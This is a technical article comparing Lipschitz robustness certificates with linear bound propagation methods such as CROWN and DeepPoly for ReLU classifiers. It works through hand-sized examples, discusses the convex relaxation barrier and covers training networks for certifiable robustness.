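# Lipschitz certificates compared with linear bound propagation

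## Two ways to certify a radius, and what makes one tighter

A robustness certificate is a proof that, at one particular input, no change below a stated size can alter a trained classifier's answer. Interest in such proofs grew after 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice can make image classifiers err. Researchers have since proposed many defences that withstood the attacks of their day but failed against better ones. Better attacks can't invalidate a certificate, because the proof covers every change below the stated size.

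Computing the exact limit on safe perturbation size is impractical for most networks. For a network built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, deciding whether any perturbation of a given size changes the network's answer is NP-complete, so all known exact methods can take exponential time. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, proved that approximation is also hard when perturbations are measured by the sum of their absolute changes. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the size of the smallest harmful perturbation to within a factor of about ln *n*, where *n* is the number of neurons. In practice, people compute a size that is provably safe but probably smaller than the true limit.

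Lipschitz certificates and linear bound propagation can both certify a radius with little compute. A Lipschitz certificate divides the gap between the top two class scores by a bound on how fast the network's outputs can change. Linear bound propagation passes linear bounds through the network for one input at a time. Which method certifies the larger radius depends on the network, especially on how it was trained.

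### Scores, margins and perturbations

A classifier computes one score per class, $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, and predicts the class $y$ with the highest score. The margin of $y$ over another class $j$ is $m_j(x) = f_y(x) - f_j(x)$, and "the margin" alone means the smallest of these. The prediction stays $y$ as long as every $m_j$ stays above zero.

The size of a perturbation depends on the norm. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 3,072 pixel values, so shifting all of them by 0.01 gives a perturbation of l-infinity size 0.01 and l2 size 0.55.

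The certified radius of an input is the largest perturbation size up to which a method proves that the network's answer stays the same. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least that large. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with a controlled Lipschitz constant, that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, and a confidently wrong prediction can be very stable, so correctness has to be checked separately. They also distinguish robustness from the ability to prove it. A network may be hard to fool even if there is no practical way to prove it, and a linear classifier is trivial to certify even if its radii are tiny.

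### The Lipschitz certificate

A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if its outputs at two points never differ by more than $L$ times the distance between the points. Suppose the vector of scores has constant $L$ in the l2 norm, and move the input by $\delta$. The score vector then moves by at most $L\|\delta\|_2$. The margin over class $j$ is the inner product of the score vector with a vector that has +1 at position $y$, −1 at position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length $\sqrt{2}$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the margin can fall by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\|\delta\|_2$. The answer therefore holds for every perturbation shorter than

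$$r = \frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) states this result and builds a training method on it. Brau and colleagues give the version for other norms, in which $2^{1/q}$ replaces $\sqrt{2}$, with $1/p + 1/q = 1$. When the perturbation and the change in the scores are both measured in l-infinity, the factor is 2.

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant $L$ of a deep network is itself intractable, but an upper bound is easy to compute. When layers are applied one after another, multiplying their constants gives an upper bound called the product bound. A ReLU layer has constant 1. A linear layer's constant is the spectral norm (largest singular value) of its weight matrix, and biases don't affect it. Tsuzuku and colleagues list the rules for other structures. For instance, when two branches of a network add their outputs, their constants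 also add.

Current comparisons use a sharper form. The last layer is linear, so the margin over class $j$ depends on the final hidden layer only through $w_y - w_j$, the difference between two rows of the last weight matrix. For a network with $N$ linear layers this gives

$$m_j(x+\delta) \;\ge\; m_j(x) - \|\delta\|_2 \,\|w_y - w_j\|_2 \prod_{k=1}^{N-1} \|W^{(k)}\|_2 ,$$

and the certified radius is the smallest value, over all rivals $j$, of $m_j(x)$ divided by the factor that multiplies $\|\delta\|_2$. This is never worse than the version with $\sqrt{2}$, since $\|w_y - w_j\|_2$ cannot exceed $\sqrt{2}$ times the last layer's spectral norm, and it is usually better. One consequence is easy to miss: the runner-up in score need not set the radius, because a class further behind may have a row that differs more from the winner's. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, call this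 certificate LipNaive and use it as their simplest baseline.

The product bound can be too large for two reasons. It may exceed the network's true Lipschitz constant, and the true constant, which has to hold over the whole input space, may exceed the local constant near the given input. Tsuzuku and colleagues list four quantities, each at most as large as the next: the margin divided by the product bound, the margin divided by the true global constant, the margin divided by the local constant, and the smallest adversarial perturbation. Of these, only the product bound takes little compute to calculate for a network of ordinary size.

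### Linear bound propagation

Linear bound propagation works with one input $x_0$ and one radius $\varepsilon$. It constructs a linear function of the input that lies below the margin everywhere in the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x_0$, then finds that function's minimum over the ball. The procedure has four steps.

**Ranges.** The method needs a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$ on each hidden neuron's input $z$, valid for all perturbations in the ball. In the first layer $z = w \cdot x + b$, so over an l2 ball the limits are $w \cdot x_0 + b \pm \varepsilon\|w\|_2$. For deeper layers, the method works through the layers in order, running the remaining steps with each neuron treated as the output. Interval bound propagation, which tracks only a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, can be used instead. It is less precise but takes less computation.

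**Lines.** Each ReLU then gets a line below it and a line above it, valid between $l$ and $u$.

| Range of the neuron's input | Lower line | Upper line |
|---|---|---|
| $l \ge 0$: always on | $z$ | $z$ |
| $u \le 0$: always off | $0$ | $0$ |
| $l < 0 < u$: unstable | $\alpha z$, with $0 \le \alpha \le 1$ | $\frac{u}{u-l}(z-l)$ |

The lines are exact for neurons that stay on or stay off, so all the error comes from unstable neurons. Their upper line is the chord joining the ends of the ReLU's graph over $[l,u]$. With $l=-1$ and $u=3$, the chord has height 0.75 at $z=0$, where the ReLU is 0.

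**Back-substitution** starts with the margin over class $j$, which is a linear expression in the last hidden layer's outputs, with the entries of $w_y - w_j$ as coefficients. It replaces each output by its lower line if the coefficient is positive and by its upper line if it is negative. Neither replacement can increase the expression, so the result is a lower bound on the margin. This bound is linear in the layer's inputs $z$, which are linear in the previous layer's outputs, so the same replacement can be repeated back to the network's input, where the bound has the form $g \cdot x + h$. *DeepPoly*, a verifier from 2019, follows this rule, which *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) sets out neuron by neuron.

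**The last step.** Over an l2 ball, a linear function is lowest at the point reached by moving a distance $\varepsilon$ straight against its slope. Hence

$$\min_{\|x-x_0\|_2 \le \varepsilon} m_j(x) \;\ge\; g \cdot x_0 + h - \varepsilon \|g\|_2 .$$

If the right-hand side is positive for every rival $j$, the certificate holds at radius $\varepsilon$. Hölder's inequality covers the other norms, as *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) shows. For an l-infinity ball, the sum of the absolute values of $g$'s entries replaces the Euclidean length of $g$.

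Comparing a lower bound on the winner's score with an upper bound on the rival's is also valid. Weng and colleagues advise putting the row difference $w_y - w_j$ into the last layer instead, which tightens the bound. The same row difference also tightens the Lipschitz certificate.

Chiu and colleagues work through a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons each, using $(1,1)$ as the centre. If we add 1 to its single output to create a positive margin, the network computes $1 - |x_1 - x_2|$ near the centre. This reaches zero at distance $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$, the true radius. The hidden layers have spectral norms 1 and 2 and the last row has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the Lipschitz certificate gives $1/(2\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.35$. For linear bound propagation, Chiu and colleagues take the ranges from interval bound propagation, which gives a margin bound of $1 - 2\varepsilon$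 and a radius of 0.5. If the ranges come from the l2 formula instead, the bound becomes $1 - \sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon$, which is exact. The lines follow the same rule in both calculations, so the difference comes entirely from the ranges. Linear bound propagation gives the larger radius in this example, but not always on trained networks.

### One family, different lines

Several well-known methods share these steps and differ mainly in $\alpha$, the slope of the lower line for unstable neurons.

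Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, derived linear bound propagation from optimisation. They replaced each unstable ReLU with the triangle between its graph and the chord, which turns the search for the lowest margin into a linear program. Solving that program for every image and every rival class would take too long. But any feasible solution of the dual problem also gives a valid lower bound, and they showed that one backward pass through a slightly modified network computes one. The dual has a free number between 0 and 1 for each unstable neuron, which they fix at $u/(u-l)$.

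In Fast-Lin, Weng and colleagues give the lower line the same slope as the chord, so the two lines are parallel. The method uses no dual problem, but Weng and colleagues later noticed that its layer-by-layer bounds are the same as those of Wong and Kolter.

CROWN does not require the upper and lower lines to be parallel. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, set $\alpha$ to 1 when $u \ge |l|$ and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, this raised the average l2 radius from 0.059 with Fast-Lin to 0.075, a 26% gain. CROWN also handles smooth activations such as tanh and sigmoid, given suitable lines. For DeepPoly, the implementation in *ConstraintFlow* (2024) uses 0 as the lower line of an unstable neuron. For many uses, the choice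 of lines matters little. For example, the algorithm in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) requires only some pair of linear functions of the input around each neuron, and works with DeepPoly, CROWN or a related method called DeepZ.

Any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a computer can search for the values that give the tightest one. The later verifier alpha-CROWN does this for each input by gradient ascent. Beta-CROWN adds branch and bound, which splits unstable neurons into their on and off cases and bounds each case separately.

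Better lines help only up to a point. Lyu, Ko and colleagues (2019), in *Fastened CROWN*, proved that if each activation gets one line on each side, and the method uses the same lines throughout, CROWN's closed formula equals the optimum of the corresponding linear program, so running a solver would not improve the bound. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, tested the best relaxation that treats each neuron's activation separately. Solving it exactly for networks trained on CIFAR and MNIST handwritten digits took more than 22 CPU-years, and it did not significantly narrow the gap between what verifiers could prove and what attacks could break.

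### A radius in closed form, or a test at one radius

The Lipschitz certificate returns a radius. Once the product of the norms is known, certifying a new image takes one pass through the network to get its scores and one division for each rival class.

Linear bound propagation takes a radius $\varepsilon$ as input and returns "yes" or "unknown". The last step can't be solved directly for $\varepsilon$ because $g$ and $h$ depend on the lines, the lines depend on the ranges, and the ranges widen with $\varepsilon$. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a binary search. They pick a radius, recompute every range from the first layer up, check the sign of the margin bound, and raise or lower the radius until it settles. Each successful test is a complete proof for its radius, so stopping the search early can make the certified radius smaller but not unsound. Brau and colleagues reserve the word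 "verification" for a test at a given radius and "certification" for a procedure that returns a radius.

Many papers report certified accuracy at a radius fixed in advance, which requires no search. These papers don't use the per-image radius, which the Lipschitz method provides without extra computation.

### Three meanings of "tighter"

Authors call one bound tighter than another in three senses, often within the same paper.

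One certificate can be tighter than another in three senses. The most direct is a higher lower bound on the margin at a given radius. Chiu et al. plot such bounds against the radius, averaged over 90 cases (ten correctly classified images with nine rival classes each). The second is a larger certified radius. Weng et al. and Zhang et al. report average radii over 100 images, each measured against one randomly chosen rival class. These averages overstate the radius against all rivals, which for each image is the smallest of its nine radii. The third sense, higher certified accuracy at a fixed radius, matters most on benchmarks.

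A margin bound that is higher at every radius implies a certified radius at least as large, and larger radii on every image imply certified accuracy at least as high. The reverse does not follow, because certified accuracy depends only on whether each image's margin bound is above zero, not on how far it is from zero. For example, an image whose certified l2 radius rises from 0.059 to 0.075 still counts as uncertified at 24/255, about 0.094.

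Which method is tighter can also depend on the radius. Both margin bounds start at the true margin when $\varepsilon = 0$, and the Lipschitz bound then falls at a constant rate as $\varepsilon$ grows. When $\varepsilon$ is small enough that no neuron is unstable, the network is linear inside the ball, so the linear bound is exact and falls no faster than the Lipschitz bound. At larger $\varepsilon$, neurons become unstable and the error of their chords accumulates through the layers, so the linear bound can drop below the Lipschitz one. The linear bound can loosen further over l2 balls because the per-neuron lines treat the ball as if it were the box around it.

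### The attack ceiling

The true robust accuracy of a network is usually unknown, but an attack gives an upper bound on it. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly nudges the image in the direction that reduces the margin and projects it back into the ball if it leaves. If PGD finds an image in the ball that the network classifies differently, no valid certificate at that radius can exist for the original image. The accuracy that survives the attack is therefore an upper bound on certified accuracy for every certification method, and a certified accuracy above it on the same images means there is an error in the code or the proof.

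A certified figure can fall short of the ceiling because the bound is loose, because the attack missed something, or both. An exact solver or a tighter verifier can sometimes show which. Weng and colleagues tested a network with two layers of 20 neurons, small enough to run Reluplex, an exact solver. The smallest harmful l-infinity perturbation averaged 0.078. The attack found one at 0.081 on average, while Fast-Lin certified 0.031, so nearly all of the gap came from the loose bound. Chiu and colleagues tested a larger, though still small, fully connected MNIST network under l2 perturbations of radius 1.0. Accuracy was 79% on clean images and 54% after PGD, and a very slow verifier based on semidefinite programming certified 53%, so the ceiling is within one percentage point of the true robust accuracy. Most networks are too large for such checks, and for them it is unknown how far the ceiling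 is above the true value.

The ceiling also depends on the network and the radius. In the experiments of Chiu and colleagues at radius 24/255, it is 59.5% for the CIFAR-10 network CNN-B and 47% for the smaller CNN-C. A certified accuracy of 47% would be the best possible result on CNN-C but 12.5 points below the ceiling on CNN-B.

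## Where each bound loses tightness in theory

Neither certificate is tighter on every network. For any factor, however large, there is a small network on which linear bound propagation certifies a radius that many times larger than the product bound does, and another on which the reverse is true. In theory, therefore, we can only identify the conditions that favour each certificate. Three networks small enough to work through by hand illustrate most of these conditions. Figures without a named source are hand calculations from the formulas in the previous section.

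### Stable neurons favour linear bounds

Consider a network with one input, two hidden neurons and the margin

$$f(x) = 1 + 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+5) - 9\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+5).$$

At $x=0$ both neurons output 5, so the margin is $1+50-45=6$. The neurons are identical, so the formula simplifies to $1+\mathrm{ReLU}(x+5)$. This never falls below 1, so no perturbation changes the answer.

The product bound still gives a tiny radius. The first layer passes $x$ to two neurons with weight 1 each, so its spectral norm is $\sqrt2$. The last row is $(10,-9)$, with length $\sqrt{181}\approx 13.45$. The product is 19.03, so the certified radius is $6/19.03$, about 0.32. The network's slope at $x=0$ is only $10-9=1$, but the length of a row doesn't depend on the signs of its entries. A last row of $(10,9)$ would have the same length, and for that network a constant of 19 would be correct.

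Linear bound propagation keeps the signs of the coefficients. At radius $\varepsilon$, each neuron's input lies between $5-\varepsilon$ and $5+\varepsilon$. Up to $\varepsilon=5$ both neurons are always on, so their lines are exact, and back-substitution adds the coefficients 10 and −9 to give a bound of $6-\varepsilon$, which is the true minimum. Beyond 5 the neurons become unstable, and the bound from CROWN's lines drops quickly, as $51-10\varepsilon$, reaching zero at 5.1. The best possible slope for the lower line extends the certified radius only to 5.11, although the true minimum there is still 1. The bound is loose because it uses a lower line for the neuron with coefficient 10 and an upper line for the neuron with coefficient −9, which allows the two copies to produce different outputs from the same input.

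Still, 5.1 is sixteen times 0.32, and the ratio can grow without limit. If we replace 10 and −9 with 1,001 and −1,000, the function stays the same and the linear bound stays exact up to radius 5, but the product bound's radius drops to 0.003.

In this example, the product bound is loose only because it multiplies the layers' constants. The function's true Lipschitz constant is 1, which would certify a radius of 6, slightly more than linear bounds do. Subtracting $100\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-50)$ from $f$ isolates the effect of using a global constant. The function doesn't change near zero, because the new neuron stays off until $x$ passes 50, but beyond that point the slope is −99. Even the exact global constant therefore certifies only $6/99\approx 0.06$, and the product bound certifies 0.03, while linear bounds still certify 5.11.

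Linear bounds have this advantage on every ReLU network at a small enough radius, provided that no neuron's input at $x_0$ is exactly zero. Until the first neuron becomes unstable, the linear bound equals $m(x_0)-\varepsilon\|\nabla m(x_0)\|_2$, while the Lipschitz bound uses the global constant in place of the gradient norm.

What happens just above that radius depends on how many neurons have become unstable and on how much the margin depends on them. Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, a preliminary theoretical paper on l-infinity perturbations, bounds the error for methods like Fast-Lin, whose upper and lower lines are parallel. A neuron with range $[l,u]$ contributes at most

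$$\frac{-l\,u}{u-l}$$

times the absolute value of the coefficient that it has in back-substitution. The fraction is the vertical distance between the two lines, and stable neurons contribute nothing. In the example at radius 5.1, each neuron has $l=-0.1$ and $u=10.1$, so the distance is 0.099. With coefficients 10 and −9, the error can be at most $19\times0.099=1.88$. It is in fact 0.99, since Fast-Lin gives a margin bound of 0.01 where the true minimum is 1.

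For a range of a given width, the distance between the lines is largest when zero is in the middle, where it equals a quarter of the width. A neuron that has only just become unstable therefore loosens the bound only slightly by itself, unless its coefficient is large, as it is here.

### Many unstable neurons under l2 perturbations favour the Lipschitz bound

Now take $n$ inputs, each feeding its own ReLU, and let

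$$f(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$$

on the l2 ball of radius 1 around the origin. The most harmful perturbation raises every input by $1/\sqrt n$, which gives a true minimum of $-\sqrt n$. The first layer is the identity, with spectral norm 1, and the last row has $n$ entries of −1, so its length is $\sqrt n$. The Lipschitz bound is therefore also $-\sqrt n$, which is exact.

For linear bound propagation, each $x_i$ ranges from −1 to 1, so every neuron is unstable and its upper line is $(x_i+1)/2$. Adding up the lines gives

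$$f(x)\;\ge\;-\frac n2-\frac12\sum_{i=1}^n x_i\;\ge\;-\frac{n+\sqrt n}{2}.$$

With $n=100$, the linear bound is −55, while the true minimum and the Lipschitz bound are both −10. If a classifier's margin were $f+10$, the Lipschitz certificate would hold up to radius 1 and the linear one up to radius 0.18. The ratio of the radii is $(\sqrt n+1)/2$, which grows without limit as neurons are added. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu et al.) illustrates the case $n=2$, where the linear bound is −1.71 and the Lipschitz bound is −1.41.

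Choosing different lines can't tighten the bound, because every coefficient is negative and only the upper lines affect the result. The slopes of the upper lines are fixed, so Fast-Lin, CROWN and alpha-CROWN all return −55.

The method loses tightness because it chooses each neuron's line from that neuron's own range. Together, the lines must then be valid for every combination of values within those ranges, and these combinations form a box around the ball. Chiu and colleagues point out that the corners of this box lie $\sqrt n$ times farther from the centre than the ball's surface. At the corner where every input is 1, $f$ equals −100, even though that point is at distance 10 and perturbations have length at most 1. A linear function that is at most −100 at this corner and at most 0 at the opposite one can be no higher than −50 at the centre, where $f$ is 0. Minimising over the ball in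 the last step lowers the bound by another 5.

The factor of $\sqrt n$ applies only to the constant part of the bound, which is 50 here. Given the lowest value of $f$ on the ball, the constant could be 5 with the same slopes, and SDP-CROWN tightens the bound by computing this smaller constant. Chiu and colleagues prove that, for a single ReLU layer centred at zero, the improvement is at most a factor of $\sqrt n$.

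The factor also depends on the shape of the set of values reaching a layer. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers an ellipsoid whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes, with half-lengths $d_1,\dots,d_n$. The farthest corner of the box around it is $\|d\|_2/\|d\|_\infty$ times as far from the center as the farthest point of the ellipsoid. If all 100 half-lengths are equal, this ratio is 10. If one is 1 and the other 99 are 0.1, it is only 1.41. So a wide layer produces a large box loss if the perturbation spreads about equally over many neurons, but not necessarily otherwise.

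The tightness of the linear bound depends on the **number of unstable neurons** as well as the total number. If $n$ stays at 100 and the radius at 1, but some of the centre's coordinates are moved to 1 or above, the neurons for those coordinates stay on. The true minimum and the Lipschitz bound are both still 10 below the value at the centre. With $k$ unstable neurons, the linear bound is $k/2+\sqrt{100-3k/4}$ below that value, which is 14.6 for 10 unstable neurons, 32.9 for 50, and 55 for all 100.

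The same formula shows why branch and bound makes slow progress here. Splitting a neuron creates two cases, and the neuron is stable in each. The bound is always worst in the case where every split neuron is on. After 50 splits on the original problem, the bound in that case is still −32.9, and there can be as many as $2^{50}$ cases. But in the one-input example, a single split at $x=-5$ stabilises both neurons and makes the bound exact.

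**The radius** can change which bound is tighter on the same network. With the centre at $(-1,\dots,-1)$ and again 100 inputs, every neuron is off until the radius $\rho$ reaches 1. Up to that radius, the linear bound is 0, which is exact. The Lipschitz bound is $-10\rho$ at every radius. Above radius 1, the linear bound is $-55(\rho-1)$, which falls five and a half times as fast as the Lipschitz bound. The two bounds cross at $\rho=11/9\approx1.22$, and the Lipschitz bound is higher beyond that.

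At the crossing, both bounds equal −12.2, while the true minimum is −0.22. A perturbation of length 1.22 can turn on only one neuron, and only by 0.22, but neither bound reflects this. The Lipschitz bound uses a slope that occurs only where all 100 neurons are on, and the linear bound uses a box whose corners turn all 100 on at once. One bound can therefore be tighter than the other while both are very loose.

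This example also shows where the small-radius argument fails. The centre is at the origin, so every neuron's input there is exactly zero and every neuron is unstable at every radius. The linear bound stays $5.5$ times as low as the Lipschitz bound no matter how small the ball is. Exact zeros are unusual in trained networks, but inputs close to zero have the same effect once the radius exceeds their distance from zero.

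### Layers whose strongest directions do not line up

Linear bounds can win under l2 perturbations even when neurons are unstable. The previous section used a small network from *SDP-CROWN* to compare radii. Without the added constant, its weights are

$$W^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad W^{(2)}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad W^{(3)}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&-1\end{pmatrix},$$

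and near its centre $(1,1)$ it computes $-|x_1-x_2|$. Over the l2 ball of radius 1, the minimum is $-\sqrt2\approx-1.41$. The product bound is −2.83, and Chiu and colleagues obtain −2 from linear bound propagation.

The product bound is too large by a factor of 2 because no perturbation is the worst one for every layer. The second layer stretches a change in the direction $(1,-1)$ by a factor of 2 and sends one in the direction $(1,1)$ to zero, so its output always changes by a vector of the form $(t,-t)$. The ReLU sets one of the two entries to zero, which shortens the vector by a factor of $\sqrt2$. For a given length, the last row has the largest output when the two entries are equal. It receives a vector with only one nonzero entry, which reduces the output by another factor of $\sqrt2$. The product of the norms does not include either reduction.

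Back-substitution uses the actual matrices. The last two hidden neurons receive $t$ and $-t$, both are unstable, and their upper lines have slopes of equal size. When the method adds the lines, the terms in $t$ cancel and only the constants remain. The constants depend on the ranges, so the bound is −2 with ranges from interval bound propagation but exact with ranges from the l2 formula. The remaining error is again a box loss, because −2 is the minimum of the function over the box around the ball.

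Misalignment can loosen the product bound far more in deeper networks. Suppose a network has 20 layers, where odd layers double the first coordinate and halve the second, and even layers do the reverse. For positive inputs, each pair of layers returns the input unchanged, so the network's Lipschitz constant there is 1. But every layer has spectral norm 2, so the product bound is $2^{20}$, just over a million. Linear bounds are exact as long as the neurons stay active.

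If every layer stretches all directions by the same factor, the product of the layers' norms equals the Lipschitz constant of the linear layers composed together, because no layer has a strongest direction that could be misaligned with the next layer's. ReLUs can still make the network's true constant smaller than this product. Some Lipschitz-constrained networks have layers of this kind, and training can also bring the product closer to the true constant.

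The product bound encloses the set of reachable values in a ball at each layer. A weight matrix usually turns a ball into an ellipsoid, and the next ball has to contain that ellipsoid. Chiu and colleagues (2026) analyse the same loss when the enclosing sets are axis-aligned ellipsoids. In the narrowest direction of the ellipsoid being enclosed, the enclosing set is too wide by the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of the suitably scaled weight matrix. For example, if the singular values are 1.62 and 0.62, a ball is 2.6 times too wide in one direction after a single layer.

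Large weights are harmful to linear bounds as well. Tang considers a single hidden layer with random Gaussian inputs and derives a minimum for the average error in a neuron's lower bound:

$$\left(\Phi(\varepsilon\kappa)-\tfrac12\right)\|w\|_2\left(\varepsilon\kappa-\frac{1}{\varepsilon\kappa}\right),\qquad \kappa=\frac{\|w\|_1}{\|w\|_2},$$

where $w$ is the neuron's row of weights and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula is informative once $\varepsilon\kappa$ exceeds 1, and from there it grows with the radius, with the length of the row and with $\kappa$. The last of these is 1 for a row with a single nonzero weight and $\sqrt d$ for a row of $d$ equal weights, so dense rows make linear bounds looser under l-infinity perturbations.

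Tang considers deep networks in which every layer has $d$ neurons and every weight is $d^{-p}$. As layers are added, the error of the linear bound shrinks to zero if $p>1$. If $p<1$, it grows without limit, on average over random inputs and at a large enough radius. The spectral norm of each layer is $d^{1-p}$, so the error changes from shrinking to growing exactly where the norm passes 1. Each added layer also multiplies the network's output by $d^{1-p}$, so the error relative to the output stays the same at any depth. Scaling down a network's weights does not by itself bring either bound closer to certifying an image, because the margin shrinks too.

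### Boxes and l-infinity perturbations

Under l-infinity perturbations, the allowed set is already a box, so enclosing it in a box loses no tightness. If each input of the 100-input network can change by up to 1, the true minimum and the linear bound are both −100. In the 2026 paper, Chiu and colleagues state more generally that, with the best slopes, alpha-CROWN's lines give the exact minimum of any weighted sum of ReLU outputs over a box of ReLU inputs. This advantage can extend beyond one layer, as in the network that computes $-|x_1-x_2|$. With l-infinity radius 1, its true minimum and linear bound are both −2, whereas multiplying the layers' l-infinity constants gives −4.

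The advantage weakens once a weight matrix mixes the coordinates. A matrix usually maps a box to a slanted shape, and the ranges of the next layer enclose that shape in a new, larger box. There is still no l2 loss at the first layer, which often has thousands of coordinates.

A Lipschitz constant for the l2 norm has the opposite problem. Using it to certify an l-infinity radius requires enclosing the box of perturbations in an l2 ball. For the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, the ball's radius is $\sqrt{3072}\approx55$ times the largest change allowed to each value, so an l2 certificate of radius 0.5 covers changes of only about 0.009 per value. A constant derived directly for l-infinity avoids this conversion but still has the misalignment problem.

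### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues identified a limit on how much better lines can tighten linear bound propagation, which applies to all methods that relax each activation separately. The tightest convex region around one activation's graph lies between the greatest convex function below it and the smallest concave function above it. For an unstable ReLU, this is the triangle that Wong and Kolter used. If every activation has its tightest region and every range is as tight as the same approach allows, the lowest margin in the resulting convex problem is a limit that no method of this kind can exceed.

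Salman and colleagues proved that, for ReLU and most other common activations, the Lagrangian dual of the original, non-convex problem has the same optimum as the dual of its relaxation. Using the original problem's dual therefore doesn't give a higher bound. Methods that draw lines around activations and methods that work with duals share the same limit, which Salman and colleagues call the convex relaxation barrier.

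The barrier would matter little if it were close to the exact value. To test this, they certified MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons under l-infinity perturbations. The table converts their error bounds into accuracies. The exact solver had an hour for each problem, so its accuracy is also only a lower bound where it ran out of time.

| Training | Radius | Attack ceiling | Exact solver | Best per-neuron relaxation | Wong and Kolter's bound |
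|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 89.9% | 86.5% | 73.6% | 64.9% |
| On attacked images | 0.05 | 93.9% | 88.6% | 76.7% | 66.9% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 84.1% | 65.6% | 38.4% | 28.7% |
| With Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 86.6% | 85.6% | 82.8% | 81.7% |

On the networks with ordinary or attack-based training, the best relaxation certifies about 9 to 10 percentage points more images than the fast bound, and the exact solver certifies at least another 12 to 27 points. The best relaxation therefore recovers between a quarter and a half of the images that the solver certifies and the fast bound misses, depending on the row. Salman and colleagues needed a cluster of 1,000 machines to compute this improvement. On the network trained with the bound itself, the fast bound misses few of the images that the solver certifies.

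They also compared radii on ten images from each data set. For MNIST networks with ordinary or attack-based training, the smallest harmful perturbation that PGD found was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. On CIFAR-10 the factor was between 1.5 and 2. Some of this gap may exist because PGD missed smaller harmful perturbations, but the exact solver's figures in the table show that most of the loss in the first two rows comes from the relaxation.

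Salman and colleagues suggest three sources for this loss, all of which appear in the small examples. Boxes drop the relationships between neurons in the same layer, as with the two copies that got different lines. Loose ranges in one layer widen the ranges in the next, as when interval bound propagation gave −2 instead of −1.41. Each unstable neuron adds some error. Tang also found that when the ranges come from interval bound propagation, continuing back-substitution to the input can give a much worse bound than stopping at an intermediate layer and using its ranges. A method can avoid this by computing both bounds and keeping the tighter one.

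The barrier applies to a particular way of relaxing a network, so other approaches can exceed it, as branch and bound does by splitting neurons. In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) relax each ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it, which gives a tighter region than the triangle. Their fast propagation method uses this relaxation without any constraints that link several neurons, and they report that it outperforms the strongest method subject to the barrier.

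Lipschitz certificates also lie outside the framework. In the 100-input network, the best per-neuron relaxation over the l2 ball still gives −55, because the chords are already the best upper bounds for the individual neurons. Multiplying two norms is a cruder method, but it gives a tighter bound of −10 because it treats the perturbation as a single vector of limited length.

### Conditions that favour each bound

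| | Favours linear bounds | Favours the product bound |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | l-infinity | l2 |
| Radius | Small enough to leave most neurons stable | Large enough to make many neurons unstable |
| Unstable neurons | Few, or with small coefficients | Many, with the perturbation spread evenly over them |
| Layers | Strongest directions do not line up, or weights cancel | All directions stretched about equally |

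These conditions often favor different bounds in the same network. An ordinary network under l2 perturbations may have badly aligned layers that inflate the product bound and thousands of unstable neurons that loosen the linear one. The small examples show the direction of each effect. Its size in a trained network has to be determined by measuring how many neurons are unstable around real images and how far the product of norms exceeds the true Lipschitz constant.

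The proof of the $\sqrt n$ factor covers only one ReLU layer centred at zero, and Chiu and colleagues rely on experiments for other cases. Tang could not show that the error stays small for arbitrary or random multi-layer networks. Even a complete theory of the errors would not predict certified accuracy, which also depends on the images' margins. Computing both bounds for an image and keeping the higher one is always valid, but the gain depends on how often each bound is higher on the same network.

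## Why networks trained for a bound are easy to certify with it

In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) trained two CIFAR-10 classifiers with the same layer sizes, one in the ordinary way and one with the product bound in its training loss. Their product bounds were 12 million and 16, respectively. At the usual test radius, the Lipschitz certificate covers none of the first network's images and about three quarters of the images that the second classifies correctly. Training for the bound made the true Lipschitz constant much smaller and removed most of the bound's slack, the factor by which the bound exceeds the true constant.

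### Slack multiplies with depth

The product bound is loose when no single perturbation gets the maximum stretch from every layer. In the previous section's 20-layer example, each layer exactly undid the one before, but partial misalignment is enough to make the bound loose. Suppose every layer doubles a change along one axis, halves it along the other, and turns the result by 45 degrees. If all neurons stay on, the composed network never stretches a change by more than a factor of 3.5, however deep it is. The product bound doubles with every layer, so at 8 layers it is 256, which is at least 73 times too large, and at 20 layers it is at least about 300,000 times too large.

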